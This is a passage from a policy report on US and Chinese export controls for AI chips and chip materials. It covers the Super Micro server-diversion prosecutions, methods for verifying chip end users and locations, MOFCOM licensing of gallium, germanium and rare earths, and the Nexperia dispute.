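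After BIS released the rule, Nvidia warned customers that they could face legal action for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Lenta.ru's *Лишившийся гендиректора техногигант предупредил клиентов о связанных с Китаем рисках* (2026), citing CNBC's sources, adds that Nvidia saw a risk of prosecution for itself. This concern is reasonable because Nvidia's liability depends partly on what it knows about its customers' customers.

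Industry's strongest objection to this chain of responsibility is that each firm knows its own customer reasonably well but may know little about that customer's customers. For example, Nvidia may sell to a server maker, which sells to a data centre, which rents computing power to a reseller, which serves a company in Shenzhen through a subsidiary in Dubai. Morrison Foerster identify the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres as key subjects for companies to raise with BIS.

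In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as closing "dangerous export control loopholes". China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the next day, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

Companies can send BIS comments until January 19, 2027. If BIS decides to raise the threshold or clarify how to count linked sites, it will have 29 days to do so before existing data centres reach their deadline.

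## Checking whether the declared end user is the real one

Most of the rules described so far work only if exporters name the chips' real end user. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China through a false end user.

### The Super Micro case

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro in 1993 and sat on its board when prosecutors charged him. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* lists the same three charges against each man:

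- conspiring to violate the 2018 Act, with a maximum sentence of 20 years
- conspiring to smuggle goods from the United States, with a maximum of five years
- conspiring to defraud the United States, also with a maximum of five years

According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while falsely presenting itself as the end user, and at least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The indictment also alleges that the men deceived the manufacturer's compliance staff and tried to deceive a Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors do not name the manufacturer, but it is widely believed to be Super Micro, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

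Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. He will be sentenced in September 2027, and Liaw has pleaded not guilty (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. In August the company denied that any of its current senior managers knew of the scheme and said it was cooperating with the investigation.

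On December 8 prosecutors announced charges against a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that some of the servers were for Megaspeed, the Singapore company already under investigation, and its customers. Shao and Chang are at large, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). All of this is still alleged, except what Sun has admitted.

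Liaw's alleged role matters because BIS relies on sellers to question their customers. If the charges are true, one of the seller's executives helped mislead its compliance staff, and a longer customer questionnaire would not have stopped him.

### How many chips

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's tariff estimate implies a price of $30,000 per H200. At that price, $510 million would buy 17,000 chips and $2.5 billion would buy about 83,000. The true numbers are probably lower, because the price of a server also covers processors, memory and other parts. Even so, the Southeast Asian company's purchases were about as large as the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October 2026.

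Constantin reports that in early October prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes three defendants who allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips for China through Thailand.

If the two largest cases do not overlap, they involve at least $810 million worth of servers that prosecutors say reached China. That figure is a minimum for smuggling, since prosecutions cover only what investigators have found and think they can prove.

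### What a seller is supposed to know

A seller's liability for a false end user often depends on what the seller knew. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided them.

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* explains what an exporter should do under this standard. The exporter first looks for red flags, meaning anything abnormal that suggests the goods may be going to the wrong place or person. If there are none, it can generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to investigate further. If there are any, it must investigate them. If it still has doubts, it should either abandon the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for instance in a licence application.

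Some of the listed red flags are decades old and easy to recognise, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated lasers or a freight forwarder named as the final destination. Newer ones are closer to the chip cases, including an advanced computing item whose real owner or user is unclear and a new customer whose managers also work for a company on the Entity List.

An exporter also may not "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach it. If a company told its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing end use, its ignorance would not protect it, and BIS would usually treat the policy as an aggravating factor. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge, so a compliance department can't safely ignore what the sales staff know.

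Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, shows how BIS applied the standard to Cadence Design Systems, an American company that makes chip-design software. BIS put a Chinese military university on the Entity List in 2015, but Cadence kept supplying a customer that turned out to be an alias for the university. The customer's address closely matched a campus address, Cadence's technical staff had installed hardware at university sites, and its finance staff had noted that the customer had no internet presence or credit history. BIS relied on what departments outside export control collectively knew, and did not allege that Cadence's only export control officer knew any of it.

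Cadence asked the customer for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved, and obtained a similar assurance from a related company. Carlson, a compliance consultant, notes that neither prevented the $140 million resolution Cadence reached with the US government in July 2025. By the same reasoning, a Chinese buyer's signed promise would not protect an H200 exporter whose own staff had reason to doubt it.

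The standard works against careless sellers but is much less effective against careful smugglers. A front company with a plausible business, a working website and an ordinary order may raise no red flags, and the exporter then has no general duty to verify the company's answers.

### Liability after resale

Chips often pass through several companies before anyone uses them. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain that Nvidia sells some chips directly to end customers and others through server makers and distributors. The few large distributors sell to many small resellers around the world.

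Under the current rules, Nvidia or a server maker is not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless it had knowledge that the reseller intended to divert them. The reseller is liable even if it is foreign, because American jurisdiction covers the chips wherever they go. BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign company without the Justice Department, but a criminal case requires the department to get the defendant into custody, which can be the hardest part. In the Super Micro case, two of the four men are at large.

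Tracing a resale is difficult for similar reasons. Investigators may need a foreign company's records or access to its buildings, and they usually depend on the foreign government for both.

### Ten methods compared

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that chip export controls assume someone can check the end user after the sale, but do not themselves provide a way to do it. Avellar and Grunewald compare ten methods that BIS, exporters or independent auditors could put in place within about a year:

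| What it checks | Method | Effectiveness | Maturity | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Tracing export documents | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| Location | On-site inspection | High | Established | Invasive |
| Location | Remote video inspection | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Location | Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive |
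| Location | Random requests to return chips | High | Novel | Relatively invasive |
| Location | Delay-based location check | High | Novel | Not invasive |
| User | Enhanced KYC checks | Medium | Established | Not invasive |
| User | Audits of KYC checks | Medium | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| Use | Comparing declared use with line of business | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |
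| Use | Audits of cloud capacity | Medium | Novel | Relatively invasive |

A "high" rating means state-linked buyers, companies using intermediaries and professional smuggling brokers would all find the method hard to evade. A sophisticated actor could get around a "medium" method, and a moderately resourced one could defeat a "low" method alone. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement and did not test the methods.

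### Documents, inspections and video

An auditor would pick a random sample of chips and trace them from the manufacturer to the final building through invoices, shipping records and warehouse receipts. The method rates low because companies can forge documents or hide their ownership. It is also practical mainly for direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries, so it would miss much of the resale market.

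Inspectors who visit a data centre can compare the serial numbers on the chips with the records, but BIS often lacks a list of what should be there. Licence applications and export filings show what a company has received over time, not what it holds today, and the general record-keeping rules do not require a stock list. Data centres with VEU status are an exception, since they must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

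The Super Micro case casts some doubt on the high rating for inspections. Avellar and Grunewald cite it as a warning, and recommend that inspectors confirm the identity of the staff who receive them and test whether the equipment works. The strongest test would verify a running chip's identity using the secret cryptographic key built into it. Inspections may deserve the high rating if they include such a test, but not if they only check labels by eye.

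Inspection by video costs less. An auditor can watch through fixed cameras or direct a staff member carrying a camera through the building. Both methods rate medium because someone could stage the scene or generate a false feed with AI. Giving unpredictable instructions during a walkthrough makes such deception harder.

All these visits are limited to what inspectors can find at the site. The International Atomic Energy Agency's early focus on inspecting particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Similarly, a chip inspector can find that equipment is missing from a declared data centre in Malaysia, but cannot tell from the visit where it went.

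### Asking for chips back

BIS could instead choose chips at random and require the owner to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate within a day or two. An owner whose chips were in another country would struggle to meet the deadline.

Suppose a data centre has declared 10,000 chips and secretly moved 10 per cent of them. The chance that a random request for 44 chips includes at least one of the missing ones is:

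1 − 0.9^44 = 99 per cent

If the owner had moved only 1 per cent, the same request would detect it about 36 per cent of the time, so the method is much better at finding large diversions than small ones.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that returns would add little to the work of a data centre, which already replaces faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which the replacement rate was about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips replaces 45 a year, so a single request for 44 would nearly double the number it has to remove that year. The total would still be less than 1 per cent of the site's chips. The embassies would also need secure storage and staff trained to recognise substitutes.

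### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

A delay-based check uses the fact that no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with its cryptographic key. Since the signal has to go there and back, the time it takes sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance in km = 300 × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

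Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 kilometres, a range that includes much of Malaysia and excludes all of China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not reply in less than 17.3 milliseconds. The real minimum is longer because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light.

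A slow reply, such as one that takes 30 milliseconds, shows only that the chip is within 4,500 kilometres of the landmark. The chip could be in Shanghai, or it could be next door on a congested network. The check can confirm that a chip is near a landmark but can't prove that it is far away. BIS would need landmarks close to the data centres it cared about, and a rule for what happens when a chip repeatedly answers late.

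The check also gives only a rough position. Each millisecond of uncertainty adds 150 kilometres to the margin of error, so a chip could move from a cloud company in Shanghai to a military laboratory across the city without its reply changing enough to reveal the move. The method is therefore much better suited to detecting smuggling from Southeast Asia into China than to policing H200s that BIS has licensed for China.

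Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A rudimentary version already exists for the H100. The high rating still seems generous for a method with no track record against determined smugglers, who could tamper with the network or a landmark. The method also works only once the chips are running and connected, so it would not detect a diversion during shipping or storage. BIS could partly address this by setting a date by which each exported chip must send its first reply.

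### Checking the buyer

Exporters already collect basic facts about their customers. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose enhanced know-your-customer checks that would also cover the customer's owners, directors, facility addresses and how it intends to use the chips. The exporter would compare the names with US lists of restricted parties, probably using commercial software that searches company records for hidden links.

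These checks rate medium because they depend on the quality of the underlying data. A new front company may have left few records, and the software can fail to trace a complicated ownership structure. The checks also cover the buyer only at the time of sale, so they can't detect a resale six months later.

Independent auditors could review whether the exporter did its KYC checks properly. BIS would then compare their reports with licences and shipping records, and look for large customers that no one had examined. BIS has no accreditation system for such auditors yet. If exporters chose and paid the auditors, they would face the same pressure to please clients as the laboratories that test H200s.

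An audit would also have to check more than the exporter's files. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the false records were meant to pass the manufacturer's internal checks. An auditor who only confirmed that the paperwork was complete might have approved the sale.

### Checking the use

The simplest way to check a customer's declared use is to compare it with the customer's normal business. A small biology laboratory that ordered thousands of chips would stand out. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method low because a smuggler can set up or buy a company whose stated business would justify the order.

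Audits of cloud capacity examine how much computing each customer has actually used. The operator takes the figures from its billing and allocation records and calculates:

total operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Take 757 H200s, the most that a data centre can rent to Chinese customers without a licence under the November 2026 rule. Running for 30 days at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform:

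989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 757 = about 7.8 × 10^23 operations

Over a year they would perform about 12 times as many. The November rule treats the two rentals alike because its threshold measures how much computing power is available at once, not how much work a customer does. To check compliance, an auditor would mainly need the allocation records, which show how many chips each customer had at a given moment.

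The method has a medium rating. A customer can split its work among several operators, each of which sees only its own part. Operators would therefore need a way to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

Capacity records also don't show what the customer was computing, which matters for the rule's exemption for recommender systems. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from data such as power consumption and network traffic. But researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who are trying to disguise their work. Recommender systems also need training, so identifying AI training would not show whether the exemption applied.

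### Combining the methods

Avellar and Grunewald concede that smugglers could evade any single method, and that most methods involve some trust in the exporter or the chip's owner. They argue that combining several methods would still make smuggling slower and more expensive.

Three checks that each caught half of all diversions would let only one in eight past if they were independent, but often they are not. One set of forged records could satisfy a document trace, a KYC check and an audit of that KYC check. BIS would gain more by combining records with a physical check, such as a reply from the chip or a visit by someone who tests it, than by adding another records check. A late reply from the chip could prompt a video inspection, and a suspicious video could prompt a visit.

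### Slow reviews and careful ones

BIS has limited resources for checking end users. The administration requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal 2027, about twice its previous budget. Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough for BIS to carry out all its duties, so they favour methods that exporters and auditors can carry out. Location checks look cheap by comparison, since the highest cost estimate for the landmark servers is less than 3 per cent of the request.

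The workload has also been growing. BIS's forecasts for the foundry rule, the withdrawal of VEU status and the H200 rule add up to 1,475 extra licence applications a year. Annual licences have probably made many of these unnecessary, but the November 2026 rule will bring more from overseas data centres.

A licence application can be under review for a long time without being investigated thoroughly. It may be waiting for an official to open it, for the exporter to answer a question or for agencies to settle a dispute, and BIS learns nothing new about the end user during these waits. Nvidia's H200 applications spent more than half a year in review, yet some of them named companies whose offices reporters later found empty. BIS would have learned more by visiting each of those offices than by waiting another month.

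Delay after a shipment is more dangerous. The $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China in less than a month in spring 2025. The manufacturer's audit followed in August and the Commerce Department's inspection in December. Even a flawless inspection would have come about seven months too late to stop those shipments, although it could have prevented later ones. How many buyers BIS visits, and how soon after delivery, would therefore measure scrutiny better than how long it takes to issue a licence.

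### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would have the Commerce Department require a location-verification mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, but it had not become law when Avellar and Grunewald published their comparison in September. The bill leaves the method open, calling for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law, which could include delay-based checks.

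The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House put into its version of the annual defence bill, could also create demand for location checks. These could provide part of the evidence for the end-user certifications in the Act's June text, but they would not show whether Tencent had let the military use its chips.

Nvidia is developing its own software to estimate where a chip is from the delay in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers. The software will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, and Nvidia has presented it as optional for customers. According to Schilling in *KI-Chip-Exporte*, the company also wants tighter control over where its chips are installed and who accesses them through the cloud.

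An honest data centre could use voluntary software to prove where its chips are, but a smuggler would not use it. BIS could require the software as a condition of a licence, or Congress could require it for all exports. Either step might deter buyers in China, where officials have warned companies that the H20 could contain a back door. It would deter fewer buyers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where a legitimate operator has good reason to show that its chips have not moved.

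## China's licences for chip materials and finished chips

China also asks exporters of certain goods to say what the goods are and who will use them. Since 2023 its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has required licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in lasers, radio chips and fibre optics. In 2025 it added several rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets and some chipmaking materials. That October it also announced that it would review exports of rare earths for advanced chips case by case, and it stopped a Dutch company's finished chips from leaving China.

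### The law and the application

The National People's Congress's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) took effect on December 1, 2020. As in the United States, a control list determines most licence requirements. An exporter also needs a licence for an unlisted item if it knows, should know or has been told by officials that the item could endanger China's security, help terrorists or contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials consider the item's sensitivity, the destination, the end user, the end use and the exporter's record, among other factors.

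The detailed procedure for dual-use goods has been in force since December 2024, under the State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024). For an ordinary licence, the exporter submits:

- the contract or a similar document
- a technical description of the goods or a test report
- documents certifying the end user and end use
- proof of identity for its legal representative, main manager and agents
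- any other materials that MOFCOM requires

The end user must promise not to change the use of the goods or pass them to anyone else without MOFCOM's permission. MOFCOM may also ask for a certificate from the end user's government.

A sputtering target is a piece of material that a machine bombards with ions, knocking off atoms that settle on a wafer as a thin film. If a Chinese company wants to sell dysprosium sputtering targets to a chipmaker in Taiwan, the Chinese company files the licence application. Any information MOFCOM wants about the chipmaker's production therefore normally passes through a supplier that may also sell to the chipmaker's rivals.

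MOFCOM has 45 working days, or at least 63 calendar days, to decide, while BIS has 90 calendar days. But the Chinese limit excludes time spent on expert opinions, technical identification and site visits. It doesn't apply if the case needs approval from the State Council, China's cabinet.

An ordinary licence covers one shipment to one end user and lasts at most a year. Exporters with good compliance systems and stable customers can apply for a general licence, which covers repeated shipments for up to three years. Either way, the exporter must report when the goods arrive, where the customer installs them and how it uses them.

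MOFCOM can also check end users abroad. If a buyer does not cooperate, MOFCOM may put it on a watchlist. Applications to supply that buyer then need a risk assessment, and MOFCOM has no deadline for deciding them. Yet the same regulation forbids Chinese companies to accept an inspection by a foreign government without MOFCOM's consent, so an American official needs that consent to inspect H200s in Shanghai. A company that breaks this rule faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, or up to 3 million yuan (about $440,000) in serious cases.

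### Gallium and germanium

China makes 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, according to *Gallium*, Schnebele's 2026 summary for the US Geological Survey. It also makes about 60 per cent of the germanium, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*. Processors such as the H200 are made of silicon, but AI data centres also need gallium compounds for power electronics and optical links.

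On July 3, 2023, MOFCOM announced that exporters would need licences for 14 gallium and germanium products from August 1. Deloitte's *China imposes export controls on gallium and germanium related Items* (2023) lists the products, which range from raw metal to gallium arsenide wafers, and estimates that an application would take about two months.

Buyers used the four weeks' notice to stock up. Global Times (2023) reported that China exported 7.58 tonnes of gallium products in July, nearly five times as much as in June, and none in August. A two-month review would mean no exports in the first month even if MOFCOM approved every application, and it did approve most of the early ones.

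USGS's *Gallium* (2025) explains that stocks outside China were hard to rebuild because every export had to be committed in advance. Under the end-user requirement, a trader who wants to buy gallium now and find customers later has no end user to name. The price of gallium in China rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 by October 2024.

On December 3, 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, MOFCOM (2024) banned all dual-use exports to American military users. It also said that "in principle" it would not permit exports of gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials to the United States. The second measure resembled a presumption of denial, but the exporter could do little to overcome it because it depended on the buyer's country.

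### A suspended ban and missing licences

MOFCOM suspended the second measure in November 2025, after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce in South Korea, but kept the military ban and the 2023 licence requirement. The White House had announced that China would issue general licences, which it said amounted to the "de facto removal" of the controls China had imposed since 2023. MOFCOM's notice did not mention the 2023 requirement.

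Hart and Funaiole (2026), in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, found little relief six months later. China's exports of unwrought gallium had fallen by 94 per cent in 2025 and had not recovered. The price outside China reached a record $1,850 a kilogram in April 2026, while the price inside China held steady. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers, reported it had generally received permits for Asia and Europe but none for the United States, because China considered its American customers "dual use".

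Schnebele estimates that Chinese plants produced 900,000 kilograms of the metal in 2025 and could have produced 1.6 million. The shortage abroad came mostly from a lack of export permits.

Hart and Funaiole offer four possible reasons for the missing permits: a backlog at MOFCOM, concern about military use, help for Chinese chip companies, and leverage in trade talks. A backlog alone does not explain why AXT got permits for some destinations and not others. Concern about military use fits AXT's account better, since gallium goes into military radar. But it would not explain such a large fall in exports to the whole world unless officials also feared that buyers elsewhere would resell to the United States. The evidence is consistent with both that fear and a wish for leverage, because either would lead MOFCOM to hold back the same permits.

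American buyers paid more but did not run out. Schnebele estimates that US imports of gallium metal rose from 11,000 kilograms in 2024 to 25,000 in 2025, as other countries replaced China as suppliers. Much of this metal was probably recycled from Chinese metal, so this supply may not last. At the average import price of $580 a kilogram, the 2025 imports cost $14.5 million, about as much as 480 H200 chips. China can therefore put pressure on a large industry by withholding exports worth very little.

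MOFCOM can also slow exports without announcing a ban. Nurmamat (2026), in *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*, reported in June that shipments had restarted. Tom's Hardware's *China strategically slows exports of critical materials used in semiconductor fabrication* describes a similar slowdown in germanium and quartz exports to Taiwan.

### Rare earths in April 2025

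On April 4, 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, MOFCOM and China's customs agency required export licences for products containing seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. *Announcement No.18 of 2025 of The Ministry of Commerce* (2025) took effect the same day, so buyers had no chance to stock up as they had with gallium.

The list includes metals, alloys, oxides, some permanent magnets and sputtering targets. Chipmakers use the targets to make chips, and the motors in their machines contain the magnets. The controls do not cover electronic products that a Chinese factory makes from the magnets, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. A Chinese company can therefore export a finished electronic device more easily than the magnet inside it, which gives foreign manufacturers a reason to move assembly to China.

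### The October 2025 rule for advanced chips

MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), issued on October 9, extended the licence requirement to foreign companies trading outside China. It used the same seven rare earths and covered three kinds of magnets and targets:

- those made abroad, if listed Chinese rare earths account for 0.1 per cent or more of their value
- those made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology
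- those made in China and then exported from one foreign country to another

The first category also included parts and modules containing the magnets. A $2,000 motor would have needed a licence if it contained $2 worth of Chinese dysprosium. The comparable US "de minimis" rule usually exempts foreign goods with up to 25 per cent controlled American content, a limit 250 times as high.

The notice set a separate review policy for chips and AI. MOFCOM would decide case by case on goods for:

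| End use | Limit |
|---|---|
| Research on or production of logic chips | 14 nanometres or smaller |
| Research on or production of memory chips | 256 layers or more |
| Equipment and materials for making or testing chips | Only for the logic and memory chips above |
| Research on AI | Potential military uses |

MOFCOM's limit for logic chips is almost identical to that of BIS, which uses the 16/14 nanometre node. But BIS restricted equipment for NAND memory with 128 layers, half MOFCOM's figure, so Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, overstates the similarity when it calls all these limits almost identical. Samsung's 286-layer NAND would be above MOFCOM's limit, while the 192-layer NAND that SK hynix makes in Dalian would be below it.

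The memory limit also seems poorly suited to AI. NAND makers count layers of memory cells, but conventional DRAM has no comparable count. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of DRAM dies, usually no more than 16. Read literally, the limit would not cover the memory that AI processors depend on most, although the logic limit would cover the processors.

The rule would mainly have affected goods supplied to chip plants. A finished H200 was not on the list of controlled goods. Even if MOFCOM had treated it as a product made from controlled goods, a $30,000 chip would have to contain $30 worth of listed rare earths to reach the 0.1 per cent threshold. The few thin films in a chip are likely to contain far less.

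Case-by-case review made approval more likely for the H200, because BIS adopted it in place of a presumption of denial. It did not have the same effect for rare earths going to chipmakers, for which MOFCOM had published no such presumption. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs expected MOFCOM's new policy to bring stricter scrutiny, and thought it would apply to all goods under Chinese export control, not only rare earths.

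The notice went beyond case-by-case review by stating that MOFCOM would in principle refuse exports to foreign military users, companies on its control lists and subsidiaries in which those companies held at least 50 per cent. SMM's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025) reports that a ministry spokesperson responded to concerns the same day by stressing the controls' limited scope and promising easier licensing.

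### What has applied since November 2026

MOFCOM suspended Notice 61 on November 7, 2025, according to ChemRadar's *Announcement No. 61 of 2025 of the Ministry of Commerce* (2025). The two categories for foreign-made goods were due to start on December 1, so they never took effect. The category for Chinese-made goods moving between foreign countries was in force for 29 days.

The suspension covered six notices from October 2025, including one that added five more rare earths, and was due to end on November 10, 2026. The day before, MOFCOM extended it by two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. Wang (2026), in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, reported a similar extension for the ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States. The main controls now stand as follows:

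| Control | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium (2023) | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to the US military (2024) | In force |
| Near-total ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States (2024) | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths (October 2025) | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
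| Notice 61, including the chip provision (October 2025) | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the April 2025 licences were never part of the truce. The Chinese company selling dysprosium targets to Taiwan still needs one, and has to name the chipmaker and the end use. MOFCOM's general powers let it consider that the targets are for 3-nanometre chips. The suspension removed MOFCOM's published policy on such sales and its claim over foreign-made goods, but MOFCOM still gets the same information about direct buyers.

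The short extension makes planning difficult. It ends 62 days after MOFCOM announced it, and an ordinary licence review can take 63 days or more. A foreign magnet maker could not count on getting a licence in that time, even if MOFCOM accepted applications during the suspension.

### Nexperia

China's most disruptive control on finished chips involved some of the simplest chips in production, made by Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech. Nexperia makes more than 100 billion diodes, transistors and other basic parts a year. It makes many of the wafers in Europe and sends about 70 per cent of its European output to China for packaging, mostly at its own plant in Dongguan.

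The United States had put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. On September 29, 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have included Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take power over Nexperia's major decisions, citing fears that its Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court suspended the chief executive.

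On October 4 MOFCOM barred Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished chips and partly assembled products. Like the letter that the US government had sent Nvidia about the H20, the order imposed a control on one company without a general rule. But the H20 letter referred to the chip's memory and link speeds, while no performance limit would have covered Nexperia's parts, many of which cost a few cents.

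Car makers use these parts in lights, brakes, airbags and engine controls, and must test any replacement before installing it. Honda stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, in late October and reduced output in the United States and Canada. In November it estimated that the chip shortage would reduce its annual operating profit by 150 billion yen, roughly $1 billion. The German supplier Bosch cut working hours at a plant in Salzgitter, and Volkswagen warned that it might have to interrupt production.

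After the Trump–Xi summit, MOFCOM offered exemptions to companies that met its conditions, and on November 9 it announced that exports for civilian use were exempt. The Dutch government suspended its order ten days later.

The exemption did not restore normal supply because Nexperia's Dutch management had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in late October, in a dispute with the Chinese subsidiary, which left the plant with less to package. The civilian-use condition excluded very few sales, since almost all the affected customers made cars, appliances or industrial equipment. MOFCOM could have allowed those sales from the start if military use had been its main concern. The timing suggests that it wanted to pressure the Dutch government.

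### The objection about trade secrets

Foreign companies complained in 2025 that licence applications for rare earths required them to reveal trade secrets. The Financial Times reported in June that MOFCOM was asking for production details and confidential customer lists. Other companies said officials wanted product designs or photographs showing where a magnet would go.

MOFCOM has some reason to ask for technical details and customer names. A dysprosium magnet can go into a car or a missile, and a buyer's signature does not show which. A drawing of the motor that uses the magnet and the name of the motor's purchaser are better evidence. But the same information would help a Chinese competitor copy the motor or approach the manufacturer's customers, and the Chinese government openly supports companies in many of the same industries.

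Beijing generally responds that its controls follow international practice, target no particular country, and allow legitimate civilian trade. Chinese law also offers some protection for trade secrets. The 2020 law from the National People's Congress requires officials to keep secret any trade secrets they learn during inspections and investigations, though that clause does not mention licence applications. China's general law on administrative licensing does cover applications, and forbids officials and outside reviewers from disclosing an applicant's trade secrets without consent, unless another law provides otherwise or national security or a major public interest is involved.

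That exception is a serious weakness, because national security is the stated reason for export controls. A foreign manufacturer would also struggle to prove that a leak came from MOFCOM, since its Chinese supplier may have seen the same documents. The complaints show that companies fear leaks, but not that MOFCOM has passed a design to a competitor.

General licences could reduce the problem by letting an exporter describe a regular customer once instead of before every shipment. MOFCOM confirmed in December 2025 that it had approved some for rare earths. These licences help large, established buyers most, because the exporter must show a record of sales and stable customers.

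### The two countries' demands compared

The closest American equivalent is an application to sell H200s to China, since that also asks a foreign buyer for commercially sensitive information:

| | United States: H200s for China | China: rare-earth magnets or targets |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | A person in the United States | The Chinese exporter |
| Technical evidence | Five figures, four of which an independent American laboratory must confirm | A technical description or test report |
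| End user | The applicant names it and certifies that it is not military or listed | The end user or its government certifies who it is and what it will do |
| End user's customers | A list of remote end users from eight countries | No general rule, but companies report requests for customer lists |
| Product designs | Not among the nine requirements | No general rule, but companies report requests |
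| Domestic supply | No delay to American orders, and a cap at half of US sales | No equivalent among the standard documents |
| Resale | Needs a new licence | Needs MOFCOM's consent |
| Time for review | 90 days, with pauses | 45 working days, with exclusions |
| Reports after delivery | No general report on installation and use among the nine requirements | Arrival, installation and use |
| Highest fine for unlicensed exports | Usually up to twice the value of the sale | Up to ten times the value for larger sales |

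The written American requirements are more detailed than China's, and an applicant can read most of them in advance. China's standard list is short, but its last item lets MOFCOM ask for almost anything. A Chinese cloud company knows before it orders H200s that it will have to list certain customers, while a German motor maker may learn that MOFCOM wants a drawing only after its supplier applies.

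The difference is smaller than the complaints suggest. BIS can also ask for more information during a review, and its foundry rule requires some small chip designers to describe unreleased products. American law gives applicants stronger written protection, because the 2018 Act expressly covers licence applications. But Congress can still publish the names of a company's customers, as the release of the H200 records in November 2026 showed.

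The two systems can also obstruct each other. China's 2020 law forbids anyone in the country from giving foreigners export-control information that may endanger national security. A Chinese cloud company must therefore judge whether Beijing would object before it lists its customers for BIS, and it needs MOFCOM's consent before American inspectors can check the list on site. If the company withholds the list or refuses the inspection, BIS may deny the licence, even if the company is honest about how it will use the chips.

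## Effects on chip suppliers and on the US–China balance of computing power

Economists have found that US export controls cost American suppliers sales that they did not replace, and that Chinese companies responded by finding other suppliers and spending more on research. Most of these studies cover goods other than AI chips. Nvidia has had no trouble finding other buyers. Huawei still produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, mainly because it lacks advanced memory.

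### American suppliers

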